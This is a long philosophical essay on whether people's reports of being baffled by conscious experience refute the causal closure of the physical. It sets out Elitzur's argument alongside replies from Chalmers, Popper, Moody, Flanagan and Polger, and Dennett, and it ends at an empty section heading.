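# Whether our reports of conscious experience refute the closure of the physical

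## Closure, experience and reports

The causal closure of the physical, or closure for short, is the claim that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Many philosophers of mind use it as a premise in arguments that the mind must be physical. Some philosophers and scientists, including the physicist Avshalom Elitzur, argue instead that closure is false. They note that people say and write that they are conscious and that this puzzles them. Since speech and writing are physical events, they conclude that conscious experience must act on matter. Their opponents usually reply that such words may not express what they appear to express.

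The dispute grew out of an older one about how the mind moves the body. René Descartes held that the mind is a thinking thing with no size or shape, yet moves the body. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to ask him how. She reasoned that bodies move because something pushes them, that pushing takes contact, and that a thing with no size or shape cannot touch anything. Physicists no longer think that all causes push, and most philosophers no longer believe in souls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) describes the remaining question as whether mental properties, such as the painfulness of a pain, make any difference to what a body does. The most prominent difficulty is now closure rather than contact.

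### Experience

Suppose someone is brewing coffee in the next room. Molecules from the pot drift through the door and bind to receptor cells in your nose, the cells send signals to your brain, and a moment later the muscles of your chest, throat and mouth produce the words "that smells good". A physiologist with good enough instruments could in principle follow this chain. There is also what the coffee smells like to you. Experience, also called conscious or phenomenal experience, is what it is like for someone to smell coffee, see red, feel pain or be sad. The felt quality of a particular experience, such as the look of red, is a quale (plural qualia).

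"Conscious" can also mean that a creature tells things apart, monitors its own states or controls its behaviour. Chalmers (2003), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, counts explaining these abilities among the "easy problems", because it only requires finding the mechanisms that perform them. His "hard problem" is to explain why experience accompanies them.

In *Dualism*, Gertler ties the term "physical" to physical science, which on her account explains things by their structure and dynamics, meaning how a thing's parts are related and the laws by which they change. For example, the make-up of water molecules and the effect of temperature on the bonds between them completely explain why lukewarm water takes the shape of a glass and an ice cube does not. Philosophers disagree about whether such an explanation could ever account for the experience of smelling coffee.

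### Reports

A report is any physical act that appears to state a fact about the subject's own experience. Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, points out that every channel by which people communicate about experience is physical: sound waves carry speech, electromagnetic signals carry digital messages, and print consists of molecules arranged on a page. A laboratory volunteer who presses a key on seeing a flash is also making a physical report. Instruments such as microphones and switches can register these acts, and if closure holds for other physical events, it holds for reports too.

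Most reports of experience are ordinary, like "I am feeling pain now". In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) calls a smaller class problem reports. In these, people express the sense that consciousness poses a special problem, such as "It is hard to see how consciousness could be physical". A more descriptive name is bafflement report, meaning a report that experience exists and is hard to explain or seems distinct from brain processes. How widespread this sense is remains an empirical question, though Chalmers thinks it is easy to elicit from people who have never read any philosophy. He calls explaining why people judge and say such things the meta-problem. Strictly speaking, he counts it among the easy problems, because bafflement reports are human behaviour.

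### Weak and strong closure

Montero (2003), in *Varieties of Causal Closure*, explains that closure is limited to physical events that have a cause because the big bang seems to be a physical event and perhaps nothing caused it. The word "sufficient" matters more. Without it, the physical causes of a bodily movement might be only part of what the movement requires, with something non-physical supplying the rest. In an example Kroedel devised for another purpose in *The Exclusion Problem*, two jurors vote to convict, and the court requires unanimity. Each vote is a cause of the defendant's going to jail, but neither is enough alone. If closure required only that every physical event have some physical cause, a brain event and an experience could jointly cause a movement in the same way. Lowe (2000), in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*, therefore defines a sufficient physical cause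 as a set of physical events, each a cause of the effect, that together make the effect inevitable. Philosophers who want to allow for chance in quantum physics require only that physical causes fix the probability of the effect.

On the weak version of closure, physical events always have sufficient physical causes, but they may have non-physical ones too. The strong version also rules out non-physical causes.

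Gertler describes two alarms that wake a sleeper at the same moment, either of which would have woken her alone. The left-hand alarm was sufficient to wake her, but that doesn't mean the right-hand alarm did not also wake her. The same could be true of a brain process and a non-physical pain that both cause a cry of "ouch". The weak version of closure allows this, since the cry has a sufficient physical cause, but the strong version forbids it. So someone who accepts only the weak version can still hold that a non-physical pain makes people cry out.

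Gibb (2015), in *The Causal Closure Principle*, lists nine wordings of the principle, ranging from "All physical effects have sufficient physical causes" to the claim that no physical event has a non-physical cause. Some authors use "closure" only for the stronger claim and call the weaker one "completeness". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one could restrict the weaker claim to events inside human bodies and it would be just as relevant to the mind.

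Kleiner offers a mathematical version that avoids the word "cause". Take a physical theory, and let D_P be the set of all the physical histories that its laws permit. A model of consciousness built on that theory has its own set of solutions, D, each of which pairs a course of experiences with a physical history. Strip the experiences out and a set of physical histories is left, written D|_P. The model describes the physical as closed if and only if

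D|_P = D_P

In other words, adding experience to the theory does not change which movements of matter the theory allows. Integrated information theory, which calculates what a physical system is conscious of from how the system works, meets this condition because it leaves the physical dynamics unchanged. A variant in which the degree of consciousness affects how quantum states collapse does not meet it.

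### Four claims that cannot all be true

The argument from reports belongs to a family that philosophers discuss under the name of the exclusion problem. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, describes that problem as one of finding a principled reason to reject at least one of a set of inconsistent claims. Applied to bafflement reports, the set is this:

- Closure (weak version): every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
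- The report premise: experience is among the causes of bafflement reports.
- The non-identity premise: experience is not a physical process.
- The no-double-causing premise: bafflement reports do not have two separate sufficient causes, one physical and one not.

A woman smells coffee and says, "I can't see how that smell could be something in my brain." By the report premise, her experience is one of the causes of this utterance. The utterance is a physical event with a cause, so by closure it has a sufficient physical cause, presumably some process in her brain. By the non-identity premise, her experience is not part of that process. Two sets of events were therefore each enough to produce her words, one wholly physical and the other including the experience, just as two alarms were each enough to wake the sleeper. The no-double-causing premise rules this out, so the premises conflict.

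Any three of the claims therefore count against the fourth, and logic alone does not settle which to reject. If closure, the report premise and the non-identity premise are true, bafflement reports have two sufficient causes. If closure, non-identity and the ban on double causing are true, experience plays no part in causing what people say about it. If closure, the report premise and the ban on double causing are true, experience is a physical process. Gertler sets out a general argument of this form, taken from David Papineau, about the physical effects of experience at large, including laughter at a tickle. Finally, if experience helps to cause the reports, is not physical, and does not merely duplicate a sufficient physical cause, then some reports have no sufficient physical cause and closure is false.

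Lowe found a gap in this reasoning. Suppose that a brain event 100 milliseconds before a bodily movement causes an experience, and that the experience, 90 milliseconds before the movement, helps to cause the rest of the sequence. The earlier brain event is a sufficient physical cause of the movement, so closure in its weak version is true. The brain event causes the movement through the experience, as the first domino fells the third through the second, so the movement is not caused twice over. If the movement is a mouth speaking, all four claims are true together.

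The obvious repair is to require a sufficient physical cause at every time at which the event has any cause. There must then be a sufficient physical cause of the movement at 90 milliseconds, alongside the experience, and the conflict returns. Lowe objects that a cause might be simultaneous with its effect, in which case the physical cause at 90 milliseconds could still be acting through the experience. He also objects that there is another moment between any two, so the repaired principle requires a sufficient physical cause at every one of them, before there is any evidence that it is there. Given the first objection, the contradiction requires both that closure hold at each time and that the physical cause at that time not act through a simultaneous experience. That is a stronger claim than the one-line definition, but it is close to the picture that usually goes with it, in which one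 can trace a movement back through the brain step by step without mentioning anything non-physical.

Strong closure removes the need for both the fourth claim and the repair. If nothing non-physical ever causes a physical event, and experience causes bafflement reports, then experience is physical. That contradicts the non-identity premise, whether or not the reports might have had two causes. Lowe thinks this makes strong closure useless against a dualist, someone who holds that experience is not physical. A dualist who already believes that experience moves the body will see the strong version as only a denial of that belief. Likewise, using reports to refute strong closure takes only the report premise and the non-identity premise, while refuting the weak version also takes the ban on double causing.

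### Which claim each view gives up

Interactionist dualists reject closure because they hold that experience is not physical and acts on the physical world. Epiphenomenalists reject the report premise because they hold that the brain produces non-physical experience that has no physical effects. Physicalists reject the non-identity premise because they hold that everything, including experience, is physical. Illusionists also reject the report premise. They hold that experience, as introspection presents it, only seems to exist, so it cannot cause reports. Russellian monists hold that experience, or something that makes it up, is the inner nature of what physics describes only by structure and behaviour. They reject the non-identity premise in the sense that experience then belongs to the physical causes themselves.

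Gertler observes that most physicalists do not identify an experience with one particular type of brain process, since creatures with other kinds of brain might have the same experience. They hold that physical processes necessitate experience, as the arrangement of a crowd necessitates its shape. She thinks these physicalists also face the exclusion problem, because a cause that is merely necessitated by the physical one still looks like a second cause.

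They may answer by disputing the no-double-causing premise, which has fewer declared opponents than the other three claims. Kroedel argues that an effect has two causes in the way a firing-squad death does only if it would still have happened had either cause occurred without the other. For example, someone with a headache reaches for an aspirin, and the firing of nerve fibres underlies the headache. If the headache had occurred with a very different process underlying it, the connections to the hand might not have been in place, and the hand might not have moved. On this reasoning, the headache and the firing can both be causes without the redundancy that makes double causing seem absurd. Some dualists go further and accept the redundancy.

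Arguments for and against nearly all of these views refer to imaginary creatures called zombies. A zombie, in the philosophers' sense, is an exact physical duplicate of a person that behaves in the same way but has no experience. Chalmers sees little reason to believe that zombies exist, but he holds that one can imagine them without contradiction, and he argues from this that experience is not physical.

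## The argument that bafflement refutes closure

Interactionist dualists accept the report, non-identity and no-double-causing premises and reject closure. Avshalom Elitzur, who works mainly on the foundations of quantum mechanics, has argued for this position from bafflement reports since the 1980s. He dislikes the position, and subtitled his fullest statement of the argument "A Reluctant Dualist's Confession".

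Elitzur first published the argument in a 1989 paper, *Consciousness and the Incompleteness of the Physical Explanation of Behavior*. He wrote that scientific theories of the mind assume physics can in principle explain behaviour completely, which implies that consciousness is passive. He claimed to have found one instance of behaviour that nobody can explain without giving consciousness a causal role. Douglas Snyder (1991) called the argument inadequate in the same journal, and Elitzur replied that Snyder had not addressed its main points. Elitzur returned to it in 1995, in a symposium on zombies in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The full version is *Consciousness Makes a Difference* (2009). In a note on an earlier draft, he wrote "I am no dualist", but said he had found "a perverse yet very strong argument in favor of dualism".

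### Earlier versions

The British philosopher G. F. Stout came close to the argument in *Mind & Matter* (1931). He reasoned that if experience has no effect on matter, human bodies would have made the same movements even if nobody had ever experienced anything. They would still have written books and argued about materialism. Stout thought common sense would find this incredible. But according to the Gifford Lectures' summary of the book, he rejected both materialism and interactionism, the view that mind and matter act on each other, and believed in a universal mind that pervades nature.

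In *Language and the Body-Mind Problem* (1953), Karl Popper distinguished four functions of language, each of which depends on the ones before it. A cry expresses an inner state and can also signal to someone who hears it. A statement describes something, truly or falsely, and an argument gives reasons for or against a view. Popper thought a physical theory could only ever cover expressing and signalling.

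Popper's main example is a machine that says "Mike" whenever a ginger cat comes into view. A causal chain links the cat to the word, but it begins before the cat arrives, with the machine in a state of readiness, and continues after the word. A person who already understands naming picks out the cat and the word as the two ends of the chain, because nothing in the physics does. Popper concluded that naming is not a causal relation, and that no causal physical theory of describing or arguing is possible. He also denied closure outright. When someone notices that a theory contradicts itself and says so, he argued, the contradiction is not a physical thing that could have caused the words. People who act on such an insight, he wrote, start causal chains "which have no sufficient physical causal antecedents".

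In *A Note on Popper's Argument for Dualism*, the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars objected that saying a word names a cat conveys how people use the word and does not describe a further relation in the world. On his account, the lack of a causal definition of naming is therefore no evidence for dualism. Popper agreed in *A Note on the Body-Mind Problem* that dualism does not follow from a point about definitions, but said his own thesis concerned what physical theories can explain.

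Popper later added a historical case in *Materialism Criticized*, a chapter of *The Self and its Brain* (1977), which he wrote with the neurophysiologist John Eccles. The logician Gottlob Frege had a major work partly in print when a letter from Bertrand Russell led him to see that its foundations were inconsistent. Frege wrote that arithmetic was tottering. The inconsistency had gone unnoticed for years, so it was not a state of anybody's brain, yet it eventually led to marks on paper.

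Frege's case may leave no gap in the physical causes. Popper admits that a computer runs by the laws of physics and can still work in accordance with the laws of logic. A program that checks Frege's axioms and prints "inconsistent" responds to the inconsistency through its circuits, which are sufficient for what it prints. Popper replies that people designed the computer to follow logic. That explains why the machine is reliable, but it adds no non-physical cause at the moment of printing. The objection is weaker against Elitzur's argument, which concerns the felt quality of experience, because nobody has a comparable account of how circuits would respond to that quality.

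### The percept and the quale

Elitzur begins with two people looking at a red rose. He uses "percept" broadly, for the brain process that takes place when someone sees the rose, including every neuron, synapse and neurotransmitter molecule involved. The quale is the experience that comes with it. The two people can agree that the rose is red, but neither can rule out that the other experiences red the way she herself experiences blue, because they would have learned to attach the same word to the same wavelength either way. Elitzur thinks that even a complete record of the other person's brain would not settle the matter, or show that the other person has any qualia.

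Elitzur holds that physical law makes percepts necessary and that other people can in principle observe and measure them. He thinks neither is true of qualia. He answers the suggestion that future physics might supply what is missing by imagining a lecture. A distinguished physicist announces a new property of particles, "loveliness", that accounts for qualia, and her senior colleagues nod. A layperson can still ask whether loveliness guarantees that his red is not someone else's blue. Elitzur thinks the answer would be no for any physical property.

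He bases the non-identity premise on this. It is a strong reason to think that nobody can currently derive qualia from a physical description. Physicalists usually reply that this is a limit on what people can work out, and that two descriptions may refer to the same process even if nobody can derive either from the other.

He also offers the reader a million dollars to become a permanent sleepwalker. The reader's percepts and actions would stay the same and nobody would notice any change, but the qualia would be gone. The imaginary reader answers that this would amount to death. The offer vividly illustrates what Elitzur means by qualia and why people care about them. It also assumes that someone without qualia would behave exactly as before, which he later denies.

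### Alice's kiss and Alice's paper

Elitzur calls that assumption the Qualia Inaction Postulate. It holds that people would behave the same way even if they had no qualia. He thinks every theory of mind except interactionist dualism depends on it. He first tests it on an ordinary action, Alice kissing Bob. The everyday explanation is that she loves him, but "love" covers both a quale and a percept, which is the process that signals from Bob set off in her brain.

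Interactionist dualists say that the quale causes the kiss, and physicalists say that the percept does. Identity theorists are physicalists who add that the quale is the percept and that Alice only perceives them as two things. Parallelists hold that mental and physical events run side by side without affecting each other, so the percept leads to the kiss while the quale leads only to further qualia. Epiphenomenalists say that the percept causes both the kiss and the quale, and that the quale causes nothing.

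Elitzur allows that someone who accepts the postulate can explain the kiss. A wilting plant recovers when watered, and we can explain the recovery by osmosis without supposing that the plant feels thirst. Likewise, wherever a quale seems to have produced some behaviour, a theorist can explain the behaviour by the percept that came with the quale.

But he is wrong to count identity theorists among those who deny qualia a causal role. If the quale is the percept, then it causes whatever the percept causes, including the kiss. Popper describes the identity theory correctly in the 1977 book, where he writes that on this theory mental processes act on the physical world because they are physical processes. An identity theorist can accept the report premise and reject only the non-identity premise.

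Elitzur then has Alice and Bob break up. Alice is sad and begins to wonder why there is a quale of sadness. However much neuroscience she studies, the question remains. She finds a new love and is still puzzled, so she talks about the problem, goes to conferences on it and perhaps writes a paper. In this case, Elitzur accepts the everyday explanation that she calls qualia baffling because she has a quale that is not identical with her percept. "We are baffled by qualia because we have qualia", he writes. Talking and writing are physical processes, so this would be a case in which a quale has a physical effect of its own, and one such case would be enough to refute closure.

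If the percept of love explains the kiss, why can't the percept of sadness explain Alice's paper? A useful comparison for the paper is an even simpler action, pulling a hand away from a hot stove. Heat damages the skin, nerves carry signals to the spinal cord and the brain, and muscles withdraw the hand. The movement is a response to the damage, which the nerves register. An account that leaves out the feeling of pain still explains why the hand moved and what the movement was good for.

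Saying "I am in pain" goes further, because in Popper's terms it describes something as well as expressing it. Still, there is a percept of injury for the words to describe. Alice, however, claims in her paper that there is something about her sadness over and above the process in her brain, so she cannot be describing that process. An explanation that mentions only the percept leaves out what her paper is about. If closure is true and she is right, the truth of her claim seems to have had nothing to do with why she wrote the paper.

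This makes bafflement a harder case for closure than ordinary behaviour, but the difficulty is in explaining why Alice would be right. Her typing is no more mysterious than a novelist's, and someone who thinks she is mistaken can explain her paper in much the way one would explain a book about ghosts.

Alice might have picked up the talk from other people, as a zombie who grew up among humans might. But Todd Moody argued in *Conversations with Zombies* (1994) that a whole world of zombies could not have originated it. Moody, to whom Elitzur was replying in 1995, imagined a planet much like Earth whose inhabitants have no experience. Their science and mathematics might closely resemble ours. On waking, they might find apparent memories that did not fit the rest of what they remembered, and they might call this dreaming. But they would not argue about whether dreams are experiences, and Moody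 doubted that they could make sense of the worry that one person's red might be another's blue.

Moody's inhabitants are not zombies in the usual sense, because their behaviour differs from ours. Still, he thought there need be no discoverable physical difference to explain why they lack experience. If so, two physically similar populations would have come to talk differently because only one of them had experience, which closure does not allow. Moody did not infer that dualism is true, and recommended agnosticism about what minds are. He also gave little argument that the physical processes in a brain could never lead anyone to invent the idea of a quale, and a defender of closure would dispute that claim.

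### Bafflement as an error

Elitzur expects his opponents to say that Alice is mistaken. If she believed in the evil eye, people would look for faulty reasoning behind her belief rather than explain it by the existence of the evil eye. Likewise, a physicalist can say that Alice misperceives her own percepts and wrongly concludes that something else accompanies them. Elitzur calls this the Bafflement=Misperception Equation.

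Elitzur thinks that calling bafflement about qualia an error commits physicalists to a prediction. On their view an error must have causes in the brain, so once neurophysiologists can identify the neural correlate of a false belief, meaning the brain activity that underlies it, they should find such a correlate for this bafflement. He predicts that they will find none. He says he would change his mind if someone proved that an intelligent system must, by physical law alone, declare that it has qualia distinct from its percepts. In that case, he says, physicalism would be true and the mind-body problem would be over.

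The prediction does not work as he words it. A 2009 review on Conscious Entities, a blog about the philosophy of mind, gives the example of a man who believes a coin landed heads. Whether he is right depends on the coin, and his brain may be in the same state either way. So there is no reason to expect false beliefs to look different in the brain from true ones. The earlier draft has the same problem, since Elitzur predicts there that a dualist's brain will contain no pattern "typical of false belief" about qualia.

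The reviewer suggests that Elitzur must mean something milder. If qualia are a delusion, some quirk in people's mental make-up should produce it. Neuroscientists could look for that quirk by tracing how bafflement reports arise and checking whether the physical steps are enough to produce them. Elitzur considers the worry that the causes of a long-standing belief may have left no trace. He replies that psychotherapists, with considerable effort, manage to find out how false beliefs arose. That is weak support, because a therapist's convincing story about a belief's origin may still be wrong.

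The milder prediction bears on closure. A complete physical explanation of bafflement reports would refute Elitzur's claim that they have none. He supposes it would also establish physicalism, but it would not, because epiphenomenalists also expect such an explanation and think the reports are true. A few decades of failure to find one would be only weak evidence against closure, since neuroscientists cannot yet trace the full causes of most sentences, including ones about the weather.

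Elitzur doesn't think anyone needs to wait for neuroscience. He offers a logical proof that no error could produce this kind of bafflement, based on what a being without qualia could conceive of. He also proposes questioning an intelligent machine about the colour red to see whether it expresses bafflement unprompted.

### What Elitzur concludes

Elitzur thinks there are only two consistent explanations of why people are baffled. Either qualia exist apart from percepts and cause the bafflement, or people are in error and scientists will eventually find the physical causes of the error. He thinks he has ruled out the second.

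He attributes a third answer to Chalmers, who holds that qualia are real and not physical but that people are baffled for other reasons. Elitzur puts this in everyday speech as "I would have said that I had qualia even if I had not", and he would suspect mental illness in a stranger who said it. The position is strange, but he has not shown that it is inconsistent. Someone who guesses the winning number in a raffle says something true, but its truth played no part in her saying it. The comparison is somewhat awkward for Chalmers, because people do not usually think of their belief that they are conscious as a lucky guess.

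Elitzur expects qualia to have other effects too. Perhaps love makes Alice's kiss last a little longer, and perhaps fear and hunger add some speed to a rabbit and the fox chasing it. Evolution can magnify tiny effects, so this would help to explain why animals have qualia. Popper similarly argued in 1977 that natural selection can explain the evolution of experience only if experience helps animals survive, and he thought this refuted epiphenomenalism. But selection also preserves by-products, such as the sound of a heartbeat, which does not help to pump blood. Elitzur's extension to rabbits is also a guess, because the bafflement argument, if it succeeds, concerns only what people say and write about experience.

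Elitzur calls interactionist dualism the option he dislikes most. He thinks it means that some conservation laws are false, which he says upsets him as a physicist, but he accepts it because he believes the reasoning is sound. Some later writers have reached related conclusions through different arguments. Reason (2016), in *Consciousness is Not a Physically Provable Property*, argues that physical systems can never be certain whether they are conscious, and takes this to imply that human consciousness violates the conservation of energy. The physicist Kent (2018), in *Quanta and Qualia*, is more tentative, giving reasons for testing whether conscious observers deviate slightly from quantum dynamics.

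### The argument in numbered steps

Elitzur's reasoning is easier to assess with its premises set out separately:

1. People make bafflement reports, and these reports are physical events.
2. Experience is among the causes of bafflement reports (the report premise).
3. Experience is not a physical process (the non-identity premise).
4. Bafflement reports do not have two separate sufficient causes, one physical and one not (the no-double-causing premise).
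5. Therefore some physical events that have causes have no sufficient physical cause, and closure is false.

The argument is valid. If closure were true, Alice's paper would have two sufficient causes, just as the remark about the smell of coffee would, and premise 4 rules that out.

Because of Lowe's objection, the argument refutes only the stronger version of closure, on which physical causes are sufficient at every moment and do not act through experience. A dualist who thinks the brain moves the body only through experience can still accept the weaker, one-line version.

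People sometimes argue from premise 1 alone. They point out that people say they are conscious and find this puzzling, and conclude that closure is false. This is invalid, because the same words could occur if closure were true. A loudspeaker in an empty hall could play a synthesised voice saying, "I can't see how my sadness could be something in my brain," and the electric current and the vibrations of the speaker would be enough to produce every sound. Any argument from the words therefore has to include a claim about what caused them.

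Adding only the claim that people have non-physical experiences does not help either, since epiphenomenalists accept both that claim and closure. To refute closure from reports, one therefore has to defend all three disputed premises.

Elitzur does not mention premise 4, and he does not need it, because he relies on something stronger than premise 2. To refute the Qualia Inaction Postulate, he has to show that people would not have expressed bafflement without qualia, even if everything physical had been the same. If that is right, the physical state of the world was not enough to produce their words, and closure is false whether or not events can have two sufficient causes.

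This shortcut makes the argument less persuasive. Most people believe, before they have any view about closure, that their experiences are among the causes of what they say about them. It is much less obvious what a physically identical brain would do without experience. Anyone who accepts closure already thinks that it would produce the same words. Saying that it would not denies closure for this one kind of event, so it cannot be an independent reason to deny closure.

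## The reply that the same words would come without experience

The usual reply to Elitzur comes from Chalmers, who agrees that experience is not physical but accepts closure. He therefore has to explain how physical causes alone could lead people to write books about the mystery of experience.

### The twin who writes the same book

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) imagines a zombie twin of himself in another universe. The twin writes chapter after chapter about consciousness, says he especially loves deep greens and purples, and argues with zombie materialists who think that physics leaves nothing out. The materialists are right about their universe, because nobody there has any experience.

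The twin's typing must have an explanation, since his universe runs entirely on physical laws. That explanation cannot involve experience, because his universe has none. Chalmers concludes that whatever explains the twin's chapters also explains his own, since their bodies contain exactly the same processes. Elitzur found this so hard to believe that he advised readers to read the passage several times.

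Chalmers finds it troubling too, and calls it the paradox of phenomenal judgment. Phenomenal judgments are judgments connected with experience. They can concern the thing someone is looking at ("That's red!"), the experience itself ("I'm having a red sensation now") or experience in general ("Sensations are mysterious"). Bafflement reports express general judgments like the one about sensations being mysterious. Chalmers credits Elitzur's 1989 paper with a vivid statement of the problem, and derives it from four claims:

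- The physical world is causally closed.
- The physical facts logically settle which judgments people make about experience.
- The physical facts do not logically settle whether there is any experience.
- People know that they are conscious.

He uses "judgment" to mean only the state that disposes someone to say certain things and act accordingly, which a zombie could share. The physical facts determine who is in such states, so if closure is true, every judgment about experience has a physical explanation. According to the third claim, that explanation does not even imply that anyone has experiences. Experience is then irrelevant to explaining why people say they have it. This does not strictly contradict the fourth claim, but it is in tension with it, because when people know something, the fact they know usually helps to explain why they believe it. For example, the existence of stars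 helps to explain why people judge that there are stars.

Chalmers argues that the same reasoning does not make memory irrelevant, even though a neurophysiologist could explain how a woman finds her keys without using the word "memory". He compares this to explaining why a man wants female companionship by saying that he is male and unmarried. The explanation does not make his being a bachelor irrelevant, because being male and unmarried implies it. In the same way, a full description of the woman's neurons implies that she remembers, but Chalmers thinks that no description of neurons implies experience. This relies on a form of the non-identity premise, so a physicalist can reject the argument at this point.

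He is more cautious about causes than about explanations. If causation were only regular succession, as some followers of David Hume believe, experience would cause reports by regularly preceding them. He finds this view of causation implausible. Alternatively, reports might have two sufficient causes, a possibility he takes seriously but does not adopt. So he does not quite deny the report premise, but he thinks people would say the same things whether or not it is true.

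Kleiner gives a much shorter version of the reply. He writes that arguments against closure from reports of bafflement do not seem valid, because people may appear to express facts about their experience when they do not. He thinks that no valid argument shows closure to be true or false, and he argues separately that a science of consciousness should not assume it.

His remark could mean that experience did not cause the words, or that the words are not really about experience. Closure concerns only causes, so whether words can be about an experience that did not cause them is a separate problem.

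### What the twin proves

Suppose someone sees a wet street and says that it must have rained. The inference is invalid because a street-cleaning lorry could have wetted the road, and we can make this objection without showing that a lorry came past that morning.

Chalmers's twin serves the same purpose as the lorry. In the twin's universe, the same reports of bafflement occur without experience causing them, so we cannot validly infer from such reports that experience caused them. Chalmers says that his twin is only a logical possibility, and that nobody should worry too much about odd events in merely possible worlds. Elitzur's opponents need only that logical possibility, though he often writes as if they believed that zombies could turn up in a laboratory.

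A loudspeaker playing a synthetic voice in an empty hall shows that words alone don't prove experience. The twin example also addresses the premises someone might add to exclude the loudspeaker: that people report their bafflement spontaneously, that the reports come from living brains, and that no other species gave them the idea. All of these are true in the twin's universe too, because it has the same physical history as ours. If such a universe is possible, no list of physical facts, however long, logically implies that experience caused the reports.

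Some physicalists think zombies are impossible, because anything physically identical to a conscious person would be conscious too. They can't use a zombie twin as a counterexample to the inference from reports of experience to the failure of closure, but they can use a world where experience is a brain process. In that world, closure can be true even though people write books about how strange experience is.

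A counterexample can show that evidence falls short of proof without weakening it much. In a town with a lot of rain and one street-cleaning lorry, a wet street is still good evidence of rain, even though the lorry could have wet it. Similarly, Kleiner's observation that people *may* only appear to express facts about experience shows that their words do not guarantee that experience caused them, but it leaves open how likely it is that experience did.

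### Whether the reply assumes closure

In an earlier draft of his chapter, Elitzur complained that only Chalmers's commitment to the Qualia Inaction Postulate leads him to say he would have written the same book without qualia. If so, the reply assumes what Elitzur denies.

The complaint is fair about one step. Chalmers argues that if we could subtract experience from our world and be left with a causally closed world, Z, then everything that happens in Z would have an explanation that doesn't involve experience. The same physical events happen in our world, so the same explanations would apply to them.

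An interactionist will reject the "if", because she thinks Alice's experience is one of the causes of her typing. Without that experience, Alice's fingers might do something else, in which case Z is not a physical copy of our world. Or they might make the same movements with part of the cause missing, in which case Z is a copy but its physical causes don't fully account for what happens in it. Either way, Z doesn't provide a complete physical explanation that we could apply to our world.

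Chalmers therefore has to assume that our world is closed to get from "my twin's words have nothing to do with experience" to "my words have nothing to do with experience". He does so openly, as the first of his four claims. He believes it mainly because physical events seem, again and again, to have physical explanations. That may be a good reason, but it does not come from thinking about zombies.

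The counterexample does not require our universe to be physically closed. An interactionist can agree that creatures in a closed universe could make exactly these sounds, while denying that our own universe is closed.

Elitzur could instead assert the report premise without trying to infer it from people's words. The twin would not refute him, because the premise is false in the twin's universe and Elitzur says that ours is different. He would still need a reason to believe the premise, and Chalmers provides a fairly good one. Chalmers observes that when people judge something truly and reliably, the fact itself generally helps to explain the judgment. The exceptions he offers are beliefs in gods and UFOs, which are quite possibly false. It would be odd if conscious experience, which people know best, were an exception too.

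But Chalmers also explains why the report premise would seem true even if it were false. Cries and flinches regularly follow pains, and people tend to infer causes from regularities. Identical twins have matching hair because they share genes, not because one twin's hair affects the other's. Likewise, a brain process could cause both the pain and the cry. The pain would come before the cry whether or not it caused the cry, so observing that order can't establish the report premise. This removes what looks like direct evidence for the premise, but it doesn't answer the argument from knowledge.

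Elitzur cannot disprove closure by pointing to what people say, nor can his opponents disprove the report premise by describing a zombie. Anyone who accepts the non-identity and no-double-causing premises still has to choose between closure and the report premise, and the thought experiment does not settle which to keep.

In another reply, addressed to Elitzur, Chalmers argues that rejecting closure would not help. John Eccles, Popper's co-author, proposed that units of mind called psychons act on the brain. Chalmers points out that we could describe how psychons affect neurons and each other without mentioning experience. We could then imagine psychons that have all the same effects but no experience. The interactionist's Alice would therefore also have a zombie twin, whose experience-free psychons guide her fingers to the same keys.

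This reply damages the argument from reports. If psychons without experience would have typed the same paper, the paper is at most evidence for psychons. But the reply does not defend closure, which is false if there are psychons, with or without experience.

An interactionist can reasonably reply that the experience of sadness itself moves Alice's fingers, so removing it would leave nothing to move them. But a physicalist can say the same about the brain process that he identifies with sadness. Interactionists who refuse to imagine the psychon without the experience can hardly rely on imagining the brain process without it, which is a large part of the usual case for the non-identity premise.

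### Whether zombies would be baffled

Elitzur wants to say that creatures without experience would never produce bafflement reports of their own accord. Moody had argued in 1994 that zombies on a planet of their own could not originate human talk about consciousness. One of his examples is the *Terminator* films, which sometimes show the robot's view with readouts along the bottom of the screen. Human audiences understand these shots because they can imagine looking at the readouts from inside. Moody thought the shots would mean nothing to zombies. He called such gaps in their language and culture the "mark of zombiehood".

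Moody was attacking conscious inessentialism, Owen Flanagan's name for the thesis that anything intelligent that people do consciously could in principle happen without consciousness. Flanagan and Polger (1995) defended the thesis in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*. They took Moody to argue that if it were true, nobody could tell zombies from conscious people, but that visitors to the zombie planet could identify its inhabitants as zombies by their language. They rejected both premises. They argued that the thesis implies nothing about whether anyone could detect the difference, because it is about what can happen without consciousness, and that zombies could develop a vocabulary for consciousness.

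They imagined how it might happen. Zombies detect trees and notice that other zombies sometimes walk into them. They invent a warning that makes a zombie turn its light sensors the right way, and they come to use "seeing" to mean having one's sensors pointed correctly. Their speech centres sometimes stay active while they recharge at night, and in the morning they report the resulting stories, which they call "dreams". One zombie might wonder whether the others go through the same internal states as she does or merely behave as if they did, which would be a zombie version of the problem of other minds.

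They also described a zombie version of the worry that one person's red is another's blue. Suppose that a certain light puts normal zombies into a state that makes them say "green". In one unusual zombie, crossed wiring causes the same light to produce the state that makes other zombies say "red". A second crossing, between that state and the zombie's mouth, makes it say "green" anyway, so it behaves normally even though its inner states are swapped.

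Elitzur replied that someone should just uncross the wires, and that the zombies would stop worrying once they had inspected their brains and found everything connected normally. He is right that Alice's problem is different. She believes that a complete record of another person's brain would leave open what red is like for that person. The zombies' words for seeing and dreaming raise a similar difficulty, because they refer to sensor positions and speech-centre activity. The stories show how zombies might come to talk about their inner workings, but not how they might come to insist that a full description of those workings leaves something out.

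Dennett (1995), in *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, thought that both sides had forgotten what a zombie is. Flanagan and Polger had conceded that zombies were extremely unlikely to evolve a mental vocabulary, and insisted only that it was possible. Dennett replied that if zombies behave exactly as conscious people do, they are exactly as likely as conscious people to say any given thing. He called zombies that can represent their own internal states and reflect on those representations "zimboes". A zimbo would be as engrossed by sexual fantasies as anyone else, and would wonder why pain has to hurt.

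Dennett went further and concluded that the supposed difference between zimboes and conscious people is an illusion. He compared imagining someone with all of a person's mental abilities but no consciousness to imagining someone with all the powers of a healthy body but no health. Dualists such as Chalmers reject this conclusion, but the reply to Elitzur needs only Dennett's more modest point that the twin cannot be an exact behavioural copy and also fall silent about qualia.

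### Same behaviour or same physical make-up

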